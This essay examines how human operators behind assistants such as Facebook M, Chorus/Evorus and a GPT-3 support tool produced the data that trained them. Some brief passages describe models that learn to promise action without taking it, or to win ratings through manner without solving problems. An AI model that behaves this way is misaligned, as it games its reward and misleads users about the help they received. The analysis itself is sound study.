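The figures for Cal allow a rough comparison of the two prices with the cost of labour. Requests that never reached an expert took an average of 2.6 minutes of operators' time and the others took 19.3 minutes, for an overall average of nearly 13 minutes. At $15 an hour, the least that Microsoft's freelancers earned in the first trial, that is about $3.20 per request. x.ai's $9 subscription would cover the labour on fewer than three meetings a month, while Clara's $199 would cover about 62. The average user in Microsoft's largest trial arranged about nine meetings a month, at a labour cost of $29. If Clara's costs were at all similar, it could keep its contractors and still make money on most customers,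 but x.ai needed software that almost never required human help.

Mortensen planned to have the software ask the customer instead. When it could not interpret a message, it would send the sender a question such as "Did you mean Monday, April 4?", so no employee would have to read the email and work out what it meant. This would improve the training data, because the label would come from the person who knows what the message meant. The benefit to the customer is less clear, since she would have to answer an extra email when she hired the service to reduce her email.

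The change took longer than x.ai hoped. Mortensen wanted a public release by the end of 2016, but the trainer who spoke to HireArt recalled that the software still relied on trainers in 2017 to make sure its responses were correct. According to IdeaProof, a website about failed start-ups, the events company Bizzabo bought x.ai in 2021. Years of highlighted emails would have been among x.ai's more valuable assets, but it isn't clear whether Bizzabo received them or had any use for them.

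### Facebook M

Facebook introduced its virtual assistant, M, in August 2015 to a few hundred people who used its Messenger app. A company spokesperson told Business Insider that "a few dozen" people, known as M trainers, helped run it (*Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*). At that ratio of roughly one trainer for every ten users, Facebook would have needed 70 million trainers to serve the 700 million people then on Messenger.

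The trainers were contractors at Facebook's campus in Menlo Park, California. The software drafted a reply to each message, and a contractor read the draft before the user saw anything. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the contractor sent the draft if it made sense, which marked it as a good reply for the system. Otherwise, the contractor wrote and sent a new reply, which indicated to the system that a better one existed. Contractors also made phone calls and did research for users. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun, whose start-up Wit.ai Facebook had bought, as saying, "Everything the trainers do, we record every step."

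Contractors in a hurry may have let mediocre drafts through, but there is little evidence either way. Facebook would not tell Huet what hours the contractors worked or how often they corrected a draft, and there is no good account of whether or how Facebook scored them.

The operators' cheerfulness did show in M's replies. Fortune (2015) wrote that M sounded like a cheerful customer service representative, and supposed that this was because customer service representatives wrote some of the replies. A model trained on those replies would presumably learn the same cheerfulness, which would be harmless.

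Users benefited from the contractors. M booked restaurants and plane tickets, argued with cable companies, drew pictures for a while and once sent parrots to a news organisation. Quartz noted that conversations were impressive when people had plainly taken over, but went less well when the software seemed to be doing most of the work. Fortune reported that M could not fulfil a request to call an Uber.

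The contractors could handle nearly any request, which made automation harder. Users could ask for anything from a restaurant table to a parrot, and each unusual request gave the software only one example of a task that might never recur. Even restaurant bookings were hard to automate. Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without people, and later raised the estimate to many millions, according to a person with knowledge of the planning who spoke to The Information in 2016.

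M could not collect examples nearly that fast. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) puts the test group at about 2,000 people, though other accounts say 10,000. If each person had asked for a table once a week, collecting ten million requests would have taken 96 years with the smaller group and 19 years with the larger. In April 2017 Laurent Landowski, one of M's leaders, told MIT Technology Review that the team sometimes said three years or five, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". Big Medium, a design company's blog, reproduced the remark.

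### Where the 30% figure comes from

Accounts of M commonly say that its software never handled more than 30% of requests. The figure comes from a February 2017 article in The Information about a change of plan for Messenger. According to the article, both M and the bots that outside businesses ran on Messenger had difficulty without human help.

The two early reports that repeat the 30% figure apply it to Facebook's Messenger bots as a group. Dice's *Bots* cites The Information's finding that chatbots on Messenger could fulfil about 30% of requests in testing. Its quotation reads "with human agents", which must be a slip for "without". Sophos' *Facebook or Google whose Messenger AI bot has the edge* (2017) takes the same figure from The Register and has "without". The 30% is therefore a test result for a group of products and shouldn't be treated as a measured ceiling for M.

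M's automation rate depends on what counts as human help. In April 2016 Facebook said that contractors reviewed every reply the software drafted, so if review counts as help, the rate was zero. Contractors may have sent a good share of those drafts unchanged, but Facebook refused to give the number. A year later, MIT Technology Review described a person taking over when the algorithms could not work out what the user wanted, which suggests that some replies by then went out unchecked. The true rate could plausibly have been near 30% at some point, but nobody outside Facebook can confirm it.

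### What M learned

*Inside Facebook's M*, an unsigned summary on the developer site BestHub, says that M did poorly with flower orders at first but came to handle most of the process after contractors had corrected it many times, with a person still checking the result. The source is weak, but if it is right, M learned a whole errand from its operators.

Better evidence comes from Facebook's own laboratory, where Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) trained several models on about 4,000 conversations from "a real online concierge service" whose human operators booked restaurants. They do not name the service in their paper, *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, but they thank Lebrun and Landowski for help with the data, so it was very probably M.

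At each point in a conversation, a model ranked 11,482 replies that operators had sent, rather than writing its own. The researchers counted a ranking as correct if its top ten included the reply the operator sent at that point. The best model, a neural network that rereads the earlier messages before choosing, succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for random choice. A much cruder method, which finds the most similar message in the old conversations and copies the reply to it, reached 13.4%. The best model got every reply right in only 1.2% of conversations, or about five of the 402 in the test.

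Bordes and colleagues give one example of what the model had learned. A user who has just heard that a restaurant is full asks for the earliest availability. The operator replies "i'll check", and the model's first five choices all mean the same thing, among them "i'm on it" and "i'll take a look". When an operator writes this, the user gets an answer after a short wait because the operator goes and looks. The model had learned only the phrase, which just delays the user if nobody then checks.

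For these conversations, the researchers had a record that an operator had consulted Yelp or OpenTable, but not of what the operator searched for or what came back. A model could learn that operators look at Yelp before recommending a restaurant, but not whether they chose it for its price, its rating or its place at the top of the page. The operators' preferences about restaurants, good or bad, were therefore mostly missing from the training data.

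The same researchers also built a simulated version of the task, with a fixed list of restaurants and users who spoke in set patterns. On this narrower task, the best model chose the right reply 96% of the time in full conversations, and a program of handwritten rules was always right.

Facebook's product changed in the same way. In April 2017 it released M suggestions to all Messenger users in the United States. The feature scanned conversations between friends and displayed a button when one seemed useful. Opus Research's *The new M Facebook takes a pragmatic approach to its Messenger assistant* (2017) lists its six functions: suggesting stickers, making payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. All six follow a regular pattern and don't require a contractor.

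It's unclear how much of M suggestions came from the contractors' recorded steps. Facebook said that its "learnings from this experiment" powered the feature, which could mean that it trained a model on the recordings, or only that it used them to see which requests were common. Facebook didn't need two years of contractors' conversations to work out that "Where are you?" calls for a location button, but it may well have learned from them which buttons people would use.

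On January 8, 2018, Facebook announced that M would close on January 19. It told CNNMoney that it had learned a lot about what people expect of an assistant and was taking "these useful insights to power other AI projects" (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). The company did not say what would happen to the recordings. Only the restaurant conversations have a documented use, and Facebook kept that dataset private when it published the simulated ones. BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook would offer the contractors new roles. The company had many openings because it was adding 4,000 content moderators to the 3,500 it already employed.

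## Chorus and Evorus: an assistant trained on paid workers' votes

Facebook never disclosed how it scored the contractors behind M. The academic researchers who built Chorus, and later Evorus, published how they paid their operators, how the operators behaved and what the software learned from them. Their assistant was tiny compared with M, but few others from the period have such a full record of both the pay rule and the trained model.

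A group led by Walter Lasecki at the University of Rochester tested Chorus in the laboratory in 2013. In May 2016 Ting-Hao Huang of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues opened it to volunteers, who signed a consent form and could then ask for anything through Google Hangouts, a chat program. For each conversation, the system recruited operators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and the operators answered together as if they were one assistant.

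The researchers told users that people were involved, but not everyone realised this. One user, apparently believing that Chorus was software, sent abuse and threats over nearly three sessions. After realising that people were reading the messages, the user apologised and wrote normally from then on.

### Proposing, voting and points

Any operator in a Chorus conversation could propose a reply, and the others could vote for it. Chorus sent the reply once its votes reached 40% of the number of operators present, which meant two votes when there were five operators. Evorus automatically counted a proposal as a vote from the operator who made it, so in that case the reply needed only one more. When only one or two operators had arrived, a reply needed no other votes. The researchers accepted this so that users would get a quick first answer.

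Operators could later vote against a reply, and each vote against subtracted half a vote. With five people present, a single objection meant that a reply needed a third vote in favour. Once the system sent one reply, the competing ones disappeared from the operators' screens, but it never formally rejected any.

Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues warned in *Chorus* that paying people for every reply and vote "will simply yield a large number of low quality responses". Their laboratory version therefore paid only 20 points for taking an action, whatever its result. Voting for a reply that won earned 1,000 points, worth one cent, and writing one earned 3,000. Each further contribution earned less until the user wrote again, and operators could make at most three contributions per user message.

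The public version gave workers points for proposing a reply, voting, having a proposal accepted, recording a fact for other workers, and waiting. Huang, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) describe this scheme in *Is there anything else I can help you with?* without mentioning the shrinking payments or the limit of three. By 2017 a vote earned 100 points, plus 500 if the reply was sent, and a successful proposal earned 1,000. A vote alone was now worth a tenth of a successful proposal, whereas in the laboratory an action alone had been worth a 150th.

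The researchers paid operators for waiting so that they would stay while the user typed or went away to think, but the rate was low. Operators earned two points a second on the page where they waited for a conversation to begin. These points counted towards the same total as points for replies, and one accepted reply was worth more than eight minutes of waiting. Operators needed a minimum number of points before they could submit the task. In the first month, a session cost $5.05 on average, with $2.80 going to fixed payments and fees and $2.25 to bonuses earned with points.

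### "Why keep asking?"

During that month, 59 users held 320 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average. In a typical session, the user sent about 8 messages and received about 18. Operators' votes stopped only about one proposal in ten.

Some imbalance is natural when several people answer one person. But operators also repeatedly asked whether the user needed anything else. A user who wanted diet tips after dental surgery was asked twice in a few lines and replied, "Maybe not now.. Why keep asking?" Another said no, was asked "Are you sure?", and then accepted an offer of cat jokes.

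Huang and colleagues attribute the repetition to uncertainty about when a conversation had ended. Users seldom say that they have finished, and some don't know themselves whether they have. Operators also had different ideas of when a conversation was over, so several might check in turn whether the user had finished.

The points may be another explanation. "Anything else?" takes a few seconds to type, suits almost any moment and gives other operators little reason to object. At the 2017 rates it earned its author at least 1,000 points and each supporter 600. It might also prompt the user to send another message, giving operators more chances to earn points.

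These explanations overlap, because pay was part of the reason operators needed to know when a conversation was over. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and a session normally closed only after two operators had declared it finished. Several operators complained by email about waiting too long, and one asked "Are you there?" after two minutes of silence. This fits the researchers' account fairly well, since people who wanted to prolong a conversation could have earned points, though slowly, by staying silent. In a later survey of 101 operators, the low pay for waiting was the most disliked of four features of these tasks. An operator who felt this way could ask "Anything else?" to try to either end the conversation or revive it.

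Some messages are harder to explain by uncertainty. When one user chose a show to attend and wrote "Thanks!", an operator replied, "Need any food on the way out?" The operator may have meant to be friendly. In the laboratory, Lasecki and colleagues had praised operators for volunteering information, such as a half-price voucher for a restaurant they had recommended. A habit of adding one more suggestion can sometimes help users and sometimes irritate them, and operators earned points for it either way.

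The researchers ran no experiment to separate the two explanations. They could have paid for answers but not for closing questions, or given users a button to end the session. They did change the points and the number of operators per conversation after the first month, and by the summer of 2017 operators sent about 1.5 messages for each of the user's, down from 2.3. But by then operators could also vote against replies, and competing replies vanished as soon as one was sent. Any of these changes could have caused the drop.

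The points had a clearer effect on the fact board, a shared list of notes about the user. Posting a fact earned points, and nobody voted on facts. Operators posted notes such as "user is dumb" and "like all the answers", and one entered the letter "a" 50 times and "d" 30 times. A few operators also voted for almost every reply, so some users received a flood of messages in a single turn.

Huang and colleagues call these people spammers, and they were a small minority. About 95% of operators had at least 60% of their proposals accepted. Still, voting for everything was a sensible way to earn points. In early 2017, 72% of operators' proposals were sent, so someone who voted for all of them unread would earn about 100 + 0.72 × 500 = 460 points per click, the same as for nearly four minutes of waiting. The published rules include no matching bonus for voting against a bad reply.

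### Three ways of learning from votes

In March 2017 the researchers added Evorus to Chorus to automate it gradually while it kept serving users. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) reports on 80 users and 281 conversations. The researchers ran the first phase of automation until May, switched automation off until late August for comparison, and began a second phase in September. Evorus has three learning components, all trained on operators' decisions.

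One component chooses which chatbots to consult. Developers can connect any number of bots, such as one that looks up restaurants on Yelp. Each bot has a rating, which in the second phase was

(replies accepted + 24.9) / (user messages since the bot joined + 83).

A new bot therefore starts at 30%. If operators accept 10 of its replies over the next 100 user messages, its rating falls to 19%. Evorus multiplies the rating by a measure of how closely the latest message resembles those the bot has answered successfully, and requests a reply from the bot with the highest result. It also requests one from a randomly chosen lower-ranked bot, because a bot that is never consulted can't improve its rating. Evorus counts an answer as successful if operators accept it, regardless of how the user reacts.

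Another component imitates operators in a simple way, by reusing their old answers. The researchers collected 3,814 user messages from Chorus, each with one to five replies that operators had accepted with no votes against. When a new message arrives, the component finds the most similar old messages and proposes a reply that operators gave to one of them. For example, when a user asked how many people "here" liked bubble tea, it suggested asking people for their feedback when talking to them. Operators often repeated a user's details to confirm a request, so a reused reply could reveal one person's address to another.

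The last component is a classifier that votes on replies. The researchers trained it on 1,682 replies that operators had approved and 674 that they had voted against and not sent. They left out replies that had merely expired, since some of those were good but the conversation had moved on. The classifier recognised 98.2% of the approved replies but only 13.4% of the rejected ones, so it would have voted for about 584 of the 674 replies that operators disliked.

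The classifier's upvotes were right 74% of the time. A program that approved every reply would have done nearly as well, at 71.4%, because that was the share of approved replies in the data.

Huang and colleagues suggest that there were too few downvotes to learn from because the design favoured upvotes. They had given downvotes half the weight of upvotes to encourage the system to send more replies. Operators also had little reason to downvote a weak reply when they could ignore it until it expired. More data would tend to average out random voting mistakes, but not this bias towards approval. The researchers sensibly responded by letting the classifier cast only upvotes.

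The classifier also relied on the record of the operator who proposed each message. Huang's doctoral dissertation, *A Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant That Automates Itself Over Time* (2018), lists the most informative inputs. The first was the share of the operator's proposals that colleagues had accepted so far in the conversation, and the next two counted the operator's unaccepted proposals. Most of the other inputs in the top 20 described the wording of the messages. An operator's record is a reasonable guide to their next reply, but it measures success with other operators.

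### The price of a wrong vote

The researchers then calculated, in points, how confident the classifier should be before it voted. If operators would have sent the reply anyway, an automatic vote replaces one of theirs and saves the 100 points for voting and the 500 for agreeing, 600 in all.

If operators would not have sent the reply, the extra vote may push it over the threshold. The researchers estimated that this would happen 69.2% of the time. Evorus would then owe 1,000 points to the author and 500 to each operator who had voted for the reply, of whom there were 0.569 on average. A bad vote therefore costs, on average,

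0.692 × (1,000 + 500 × 0.569) = 889 points.

Let T be the share of good replies that the classifier votes for and F the share of bad ones. The researchers' estimate of the points saved per reply is

600T − 889F.

With no minimum confidence, T was 0.982 and F was 0.866, so the classifier lost about 180 points per reply. The researchers' formula put the best minimum at 0.65, and they chose 0.7 to be slightly stricter. At 0.7, T was 0.745 and 82.3% of the classifier's votes went to good replies, which implies that F was about 0.40. This saved roughly 90 points, or a tenth of a cent at the laboratory's exchange rate.

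The formula counts only payments to operators and leaves out any cost to the user. Huang and colleagues mention that a bad reply disturbs the conversation, and their stricter setting suggests they cared about this. If each bad reply that gets through also costs the user the equivalent of L points, the saving becomes about 91 − 0.28L, which disappears once L passes 330, or a third of a cent.

The formula also gives good and bad replies equal weight, although good ones outnumbered bad ones by five to two in the training data. Correcting for this raises the limit on L to about 2,700 points, which is still less than three cents. Most people would value the time spent following up one bad restaurant suggestion at more than that. A company using the corrected formula to minimise its wage bill would also have little reason to require a minimum confidence, because the classifier would save about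 200 points per reply without one and 217 with the chosen one.

### The stock-phrase bot

For the first phase, the researchers connected four chatbots. One was the component that reused old Chorus answers, another searched transcripts of celebrity interviews, and a third was Cleverbot, an existing chatbot. The fourth, Filler Bot, chose at random, regardless of the conversation, from 13 stock phrases the researchers had picked from the Chorus records, including "Thanks" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?"

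In this phase, a bot's reply needed one operator's vote. Operators accepted 41.67% of Filler Bot's proposals, compared with 33.33% for the interview bot and 30.99% for each of the other two. Filler Bot's stock phrases sometimes happened to fit. When a user asked exactly where some wildfires were burning, operators sent its reply, "Can you provide some more details?" Huang and colleagues suggest that operators often found such commonplace replies acceptable.

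In the second phase a bot's reply needed two votes, and Filler Bot lost its lead to the bot that reused old answers. The higher threshold doesn't by itself explain why. If four operators are present and each independently has a 12.6% chance of voting for one of Filler Bot's stock phrases, at least one will do so 42% of the time and at least two 8% of the time. The same calculation for the reused answers gives a drop from 31% to 4%, so Filler Bot would have stayed ahead.

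The reversal most likely happened because operators agreed with each other more about the reused answers. Several operators could see when a reused answer fitted the question, whereas a stock phrase may have needed only the vote of the least demanding operator. If so, asking for a second vote was an easy and effective way to filter out replies that nobody much wanted.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The second phase covered only 39 conversations, about half of them without bots, and the researchers changed other things at the same time. Evorus consulted bots every ten seconds instead of every thirty, so stock phrases must have become tiresome sooner. It had also begun choosing bots by topic. Huang's dissertation later gives acceptance rates of only 5% to 15% for the bots, presumably from this stricter phase.

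### Cheaper messages

Bots supplied 12.44% of the messages that users received in the first phase. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2019) reports averages of 1.93 messages from bots and 13.58 from operators per conversation. An operator had to approve each bot message, so the automation rate was, strictly, still zero. The bots' messages added to the operators' messages rather than replacing them, since operators had sent an average of 12.98 per conversation with the bots switched off.

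The average message cost $0.211 without automation and $0.142 with it, about a third less. But conversations in the automated phase contained more messages, so the average conversation cost only about a fifth less, $2.20 compared with $2.74.

Automation also probably did not save all of those 54 cents. Automatic voting reduced the average number of human votes per message from 1.23 to 1.06, which would save about 100 points a message. At the laboratory's exchange rate, that is less than two cents per conversation. The two phases ran at different times with mostly different users, and the fixed cost of recruiting operators may have differed too.

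To compare quality, the researchers had eight Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Operators only (46 conversations) | With bots (54 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 3.74 |
| Responsiveness | 3.88 | 3.52 |
| Comfort | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Huang and colleagues concluded from the similar scores that automation had not made conversations worse. That is a generous reading, since clarity and responsiveness fell about three times as far as the other two measures rose, and the paper gives no significance test for these ratings. The raters also did the same kind of paid work as the operators, and may have minded stock phrases less than a user waiting for an answer would.

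In the second phase, the researchers asked users themselves how satisfied they were, and 13 of 30 replied. The four whose conversations included bots gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, and the other nine gave 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, and four volunteers are too few to show whether bots affected satisfaction. Evorus didn't use these users' ratings for training.

### Two years of use

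By 2018 more than 420 people had used Chorus in over 2,200 sessions. Huang wrote in his dissertation that both systems had encouraged operators to give more replies. He saw this as an advantage because users often ignored a wrong answer when a correct one arrived beside it. The long-windedness was therefore partly a choice by the researchers, who built it into the vote weights. The points gave operators their own reason to go along with it.

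Some operators also learned over time to exploit the voting. Huang describes three who entered the same conversation and approved each other's messages. The user wanted something to do that evening in Sunnyvale, California, and received replies such as "nice", "yeahh" and "woww". The only honest operator could not outvote them. A second honest operator would not have helped, because three votes in favour minus two half-votes against leaves two, exactly the threshold for five people. Huang suspected that the three accounts belonged to one person or one household.

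Automatic voting could make this worse. Operators who always approve each other's messages build up excellent acceptance records, and those records were the most informative input to the classifier. The researchers removed messages from known malicious operators before reusing old answers, but this doesn't remove messages from operators they haven't caught.

Another operator apparently wrote to Chorus as a user and then accepted the paid task of replying. Huang discovered this when the operator, whom he had blocked for sending nonsense, complained from the user's email address. In the records, that user had seemed content with the nonsense. Any system trained on such a conversation would learn from what one person did to get paid.

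Huang suggested employing operators in-house, so that the provider would know who they were and could train them. He also considered adding a button for reporting bad colleagues, but most of the operators he consulted opposed it because they expected spammers to use it against good operators.

A harder problem is that honest operators can disagree. In his 2019 paper, Huang wrote that the system assumed most operators would recognise the same replies as good, and that this sometimes failed on subjective questions. In 2016, one user asked who should be the Democratic candidate for president, and the operators sent two answers for Bernie Sanders and one for Hillary Clinton. Huang proposed detecting such topics and changing the voting rule for them. Under the existing rule, an opinion needed only two votes out of five to be sent as the assistant's own, and if nobody voted against it, Evorus could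 store it and reuse it for the next person who asked.

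## A customer-support assistant trained on its best agents

Evorus treated a reply as a success if other operators accepted it, whatever the user thought. In 2020 a large American software company began giving its support staff a tool that learned partly from customers' outcomes. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the tool's introduction using data on 5,172 operators, or support agents. Their study is the best evidence of a case where operators' scores and users' interests mostly agreed.

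The company sells business software to small firms in the United States. The paper does not name it, but an instruction reproduced in the appendix refers to Intuit's customer support. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, many for contractor firms. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and half were about payroll, taxes or account access. Customers talked to a person and did not see the software, the reverse of the arrangement at x.ai or nate.

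### How the tool learned

A separate AI firm built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-3. It read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. The tool suggested nothing on topics with too little training data.

The AI firm trained the assistant on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent resolved the problem and how long that took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It then used a method similar to RLHF to favour replies that expressed empathy or gave suitable documentation, and to discourage unprofessional language. The assistant therefore also learned what the firm thought good service sounded like.

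The software company scored its agents on average handling time, the share of chats they resolved, and *net promoter score*. The last is the percentage of randomly surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank agents by their average position on all three measures. They do not say how the AI firm chose its top performers, but its rule was presumably similar.

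Filtering training chats by outcome labels can correct an operator's habits, but only partly. The operator in the earlier travel example sends a stock reply 90% of the time. Suppose stock replies solve 30% of users' problems and careful replies solve 90%. If the company trains its model only on chats that ended in a solution, the stock replies among them make up 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all chats, and the careful ones 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The model then still sends the stock reply 75% of the time, because the operator wrote so few careful replies. A model that instead used the labels to predict which reply was more likely to work, and sent that one, would always choose the careful reply.

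Adding speed to the labels can make the problem worse. A stock reply takes one minute and a careful one takes six, so stock replies solve 0.3 problems per minute and careful ones 0.15. If the company weights its training chats by those figures, the model sends the stock reply 95% of the time, more often than the operator did. The support tool learned from both resolution and handling time, and the paper doesn't say how the AI firm balanced them, so data on outcomes is needed to tell whether the tool helped customers.

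### Faster chats, and better novices

In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 workers and gave the tool to about half of them, chosen at random. It gave the tool to many more agents that autumn and winter. Agents got access at different times because only two people taught the three-hour introductory session and the budget limited the number of accounts. The researchers measured how each agent's results changed after getting the tool, and compared this with the changes among agents who did not yet have it. Managers decided who went first and tended to choose agents who were already more productive, but comparing agents with their own earlier results should remove most of this bias.

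| Average per agent | Before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1 (not significant) |

The main result was a 15% rise in problems resolved per hour, nearly all of it due to speed. Agents handled 0.37 more chats per hour, which at the old resolution rate of 82% would mean 0.30 more problems resolved. The average customer saved almost four minutes and was about as likely as before to get an answer and to recommend the agent. The company's gain was more obvious, since by the researchers' rough calculation it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work.

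Customers of weaker agents benefited more. With the tool, the lowest-ranked fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, and agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more per hour. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. Their resolution rates and customer ratings also improved.

The highest-ranked fifth of agents resolved no more problems per hour than before. Their resolution rates and customer ratings fell by small but statistically significant amounts, so customers who reached them were slightly worse off.

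Customers also became more polite. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of messages from −1 to 1, and customers' average score rose by 0.18, half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points, or almost a quarter. It is a little odd that customers' ratings did not change too. The net promoter score was already 80, which may have left little room for improvement, or customers may have enjoyed the conversations more without getting more help from them. Li told Eastwood, in *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI*, that the model seemed to change how agents responded, "leaving the customer thinking the situation has been resolved". She evidently meant this as praise, but customers can be wrong about whether a problem has been resolved, and the resolution rate barely changed.

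### Did novices come to write like the best agents?

To test this, the researchers turned the agents' messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have a similar meaning or style. They scored closeness from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68.

Without the tool, the messages of the best and worst fifths of agents had a steady similarity of 0.55. Among agents with the tool, it rose to 0.61. For comparison, a top agent's own messages from before and after getting the tool had a similarity of about 0.67, so the tool closed roughly half of the gap between 0.55 and 0.67. The weaker agents' writing changed more than the stronger agents' did, which suggests that the similarity rose mostly because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.

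Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since what agents write also depends on what customers ask. Two agents who paste the same suggestions will also sound alike, whether or not either has learned anything. The tool's occasional outages provide a better test of learning. During them, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. The estimates are noisy and cover only the length of chats, because the company calculated resolution rates monthly. They show that agents had learned to finish sooner, which could mean better diagnosis or just quicker conversation.

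What the novices learned matters for the same reason that M's "i'll check" did. The support tool had learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" are associated with good outcomes. Good agents may well write such phrases, but they also ask more questions before offering a solution, and those questions are probably what help solve the problem. The novices' higher resolution rates suggest that they learned more than phrases from the tool, and its links to the right documents may have helped as much as anything the best agents wrote. Nobody compared the tool with one trained equally on everyone's chats, so the study can't show how much giving extra weight to top performers contributed.

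### Why scores and customers mostly agreed

The company's algorithm for judging whether a problem was resolved used the text of the chat and the customer's later dealings with the company, so agents couldn't easily raise their resolution rate by declaring a problem solved. Customers' ratings also counted towards agents' scores. An agent who hurried people off the chat would have scored well on handling time but probably poorly on resolution and customer ratings.

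The pay rule was less balanced. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets, such as chats per hour or resolution rate, made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The paper's examples of these targets do not include customer ratings.

Agents could also reject bad suggestions, and on average they followed only 38% of all the suggestions they received. This protected customers from the tool's mistakes, but only when agents made the effort to judge the suggestions. The best agents followed more suggestions as the months passed, even though the quality of their chats had declined. The researchers suspect that some of them accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. A bonus for chats per hour would encourage this, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

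None of the three scores measures everything a customer wants. A customer who gets a wrong answer about payroll tax might be satisfied, not contact support again for months, and have the case counted as resolved until the tax office contacts them about the error. Contractor firms also didn't record quality consistently, so the resolution results are based on little more than half as many monthly observations as the speed results.

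### What happened at Alibaba

The original study covers one company with a fairly stable product, and a model that is now several generations old. The closest later test is a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. About half received an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat about a refund, return or similar problem.

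Agents with the assistant identified problems 8% faster, although whole chats became only 1% shorter. Their average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But about 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant had no detectable effect on that figure. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer had not changed. An agent could explain a refusal faster and more pleasantly, but still couldn't grant a refund. Ratings alone would be a risky training label, because a model could learn to earn higher ratings through its manner without solving more problems.

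The pattern across agents was similar but sharper. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also contacted support again slightly more often. Over-reliance is unlikely to explain the top agents' decline, since they used the assistant in 18% of chats and the bottom agents used it in 39%. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the researchers think the assistant disrupted how the best agents switched between them. In line with this explanation, those agents took longer to reply late in a chat, and most of the extra returning customers wrote again within ten minutes. However, the evidence that the agents spent more time away in other chats is statistically weak.

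Alibaba trained its assistant on service chats and order records, and the paper doesn't mention giving extra weight to top agents' work. The experiment therefore supports the finding that suggestions help weaker agents most, but doesn't show whether copying the best agents is the reason. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of tool, which gave feedback to guide the training of call-centre agents at a financial services company. Handling time fell by 10%, and by more among newer staff.

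Less skilled workers do not always gain the most from AI help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot mainly helped the skilled ones, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale.

### Paying the agents whose work is copied

The best support agents supplied many of the examples that made the tool useful, but the tool did not make them more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had no data on individual pay, describe no payment for these examples and suggest that companies may need to start paying for them.

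Top agents could even lose money. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them. If the tool helps so many novices reach a target that the company raises it for everyone, a top agent whose speed hasn't changed may miss the bonus.

A company could answer that it already pays agents for their chats and owns the recordings. It would also struggle to work out whose chats lay behind a given suggestion. The better argument for paying is that if top agents increasingly send the tool's suggestions, they write fewer new solutions for the next version to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this by June 2021, when their data end. Agents who joined later, and so received a more recently updated version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. But less than a year of use may be too short for a decline to appear.

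Paying agents a fee for every chat that the AI firm selected for training would create another score and give them a reason to prefer easy problems and cheerful customers. One manager said that some contact centres already assign skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. Paying an hourly wage for that work would avoid a new score, but no real customer would react to the replies, so the AI firm would have no outcomes to label them with.

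## Paid chat operators behind companion and dating services

Unlike a software company, which saves money when its support agents finish a chat sooner, a dating site that charges for each message loses money when a conversation ends. Some of these sites depend on operators who pose as the people users think they have met. Former operators and undercover reporters have described this work in detail. It is much less certain whether the conversations have also trained AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner).

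### Michael Geoffrey Asia's job

In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025) describes working as a paid chat operator from a single room in Mathare, a slum in Nairobi. He had trained for a career in air cargo but found no job in it, so he labeled data for the contractor Sama. The pay didn't cover his family's needs. After colleagues told him about "chat moderation", he took a job with New Media Services, which had advertised for a text chat operator. He also interviewed seven colleagues for his testimony, which appeared through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that publishes workers' own accounts.

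The job was to hold romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. Asia usually had three to five of these at once, and might be a 24-year-old lesbian student from California in one window and a 30-year-old gay man from Florida in another. Several operators shared each identity across shifts, so he often took over a conversation that had been going on for days and had to read back through it so the user wouldn't notice the change. He could not refuse or skip a conversation.

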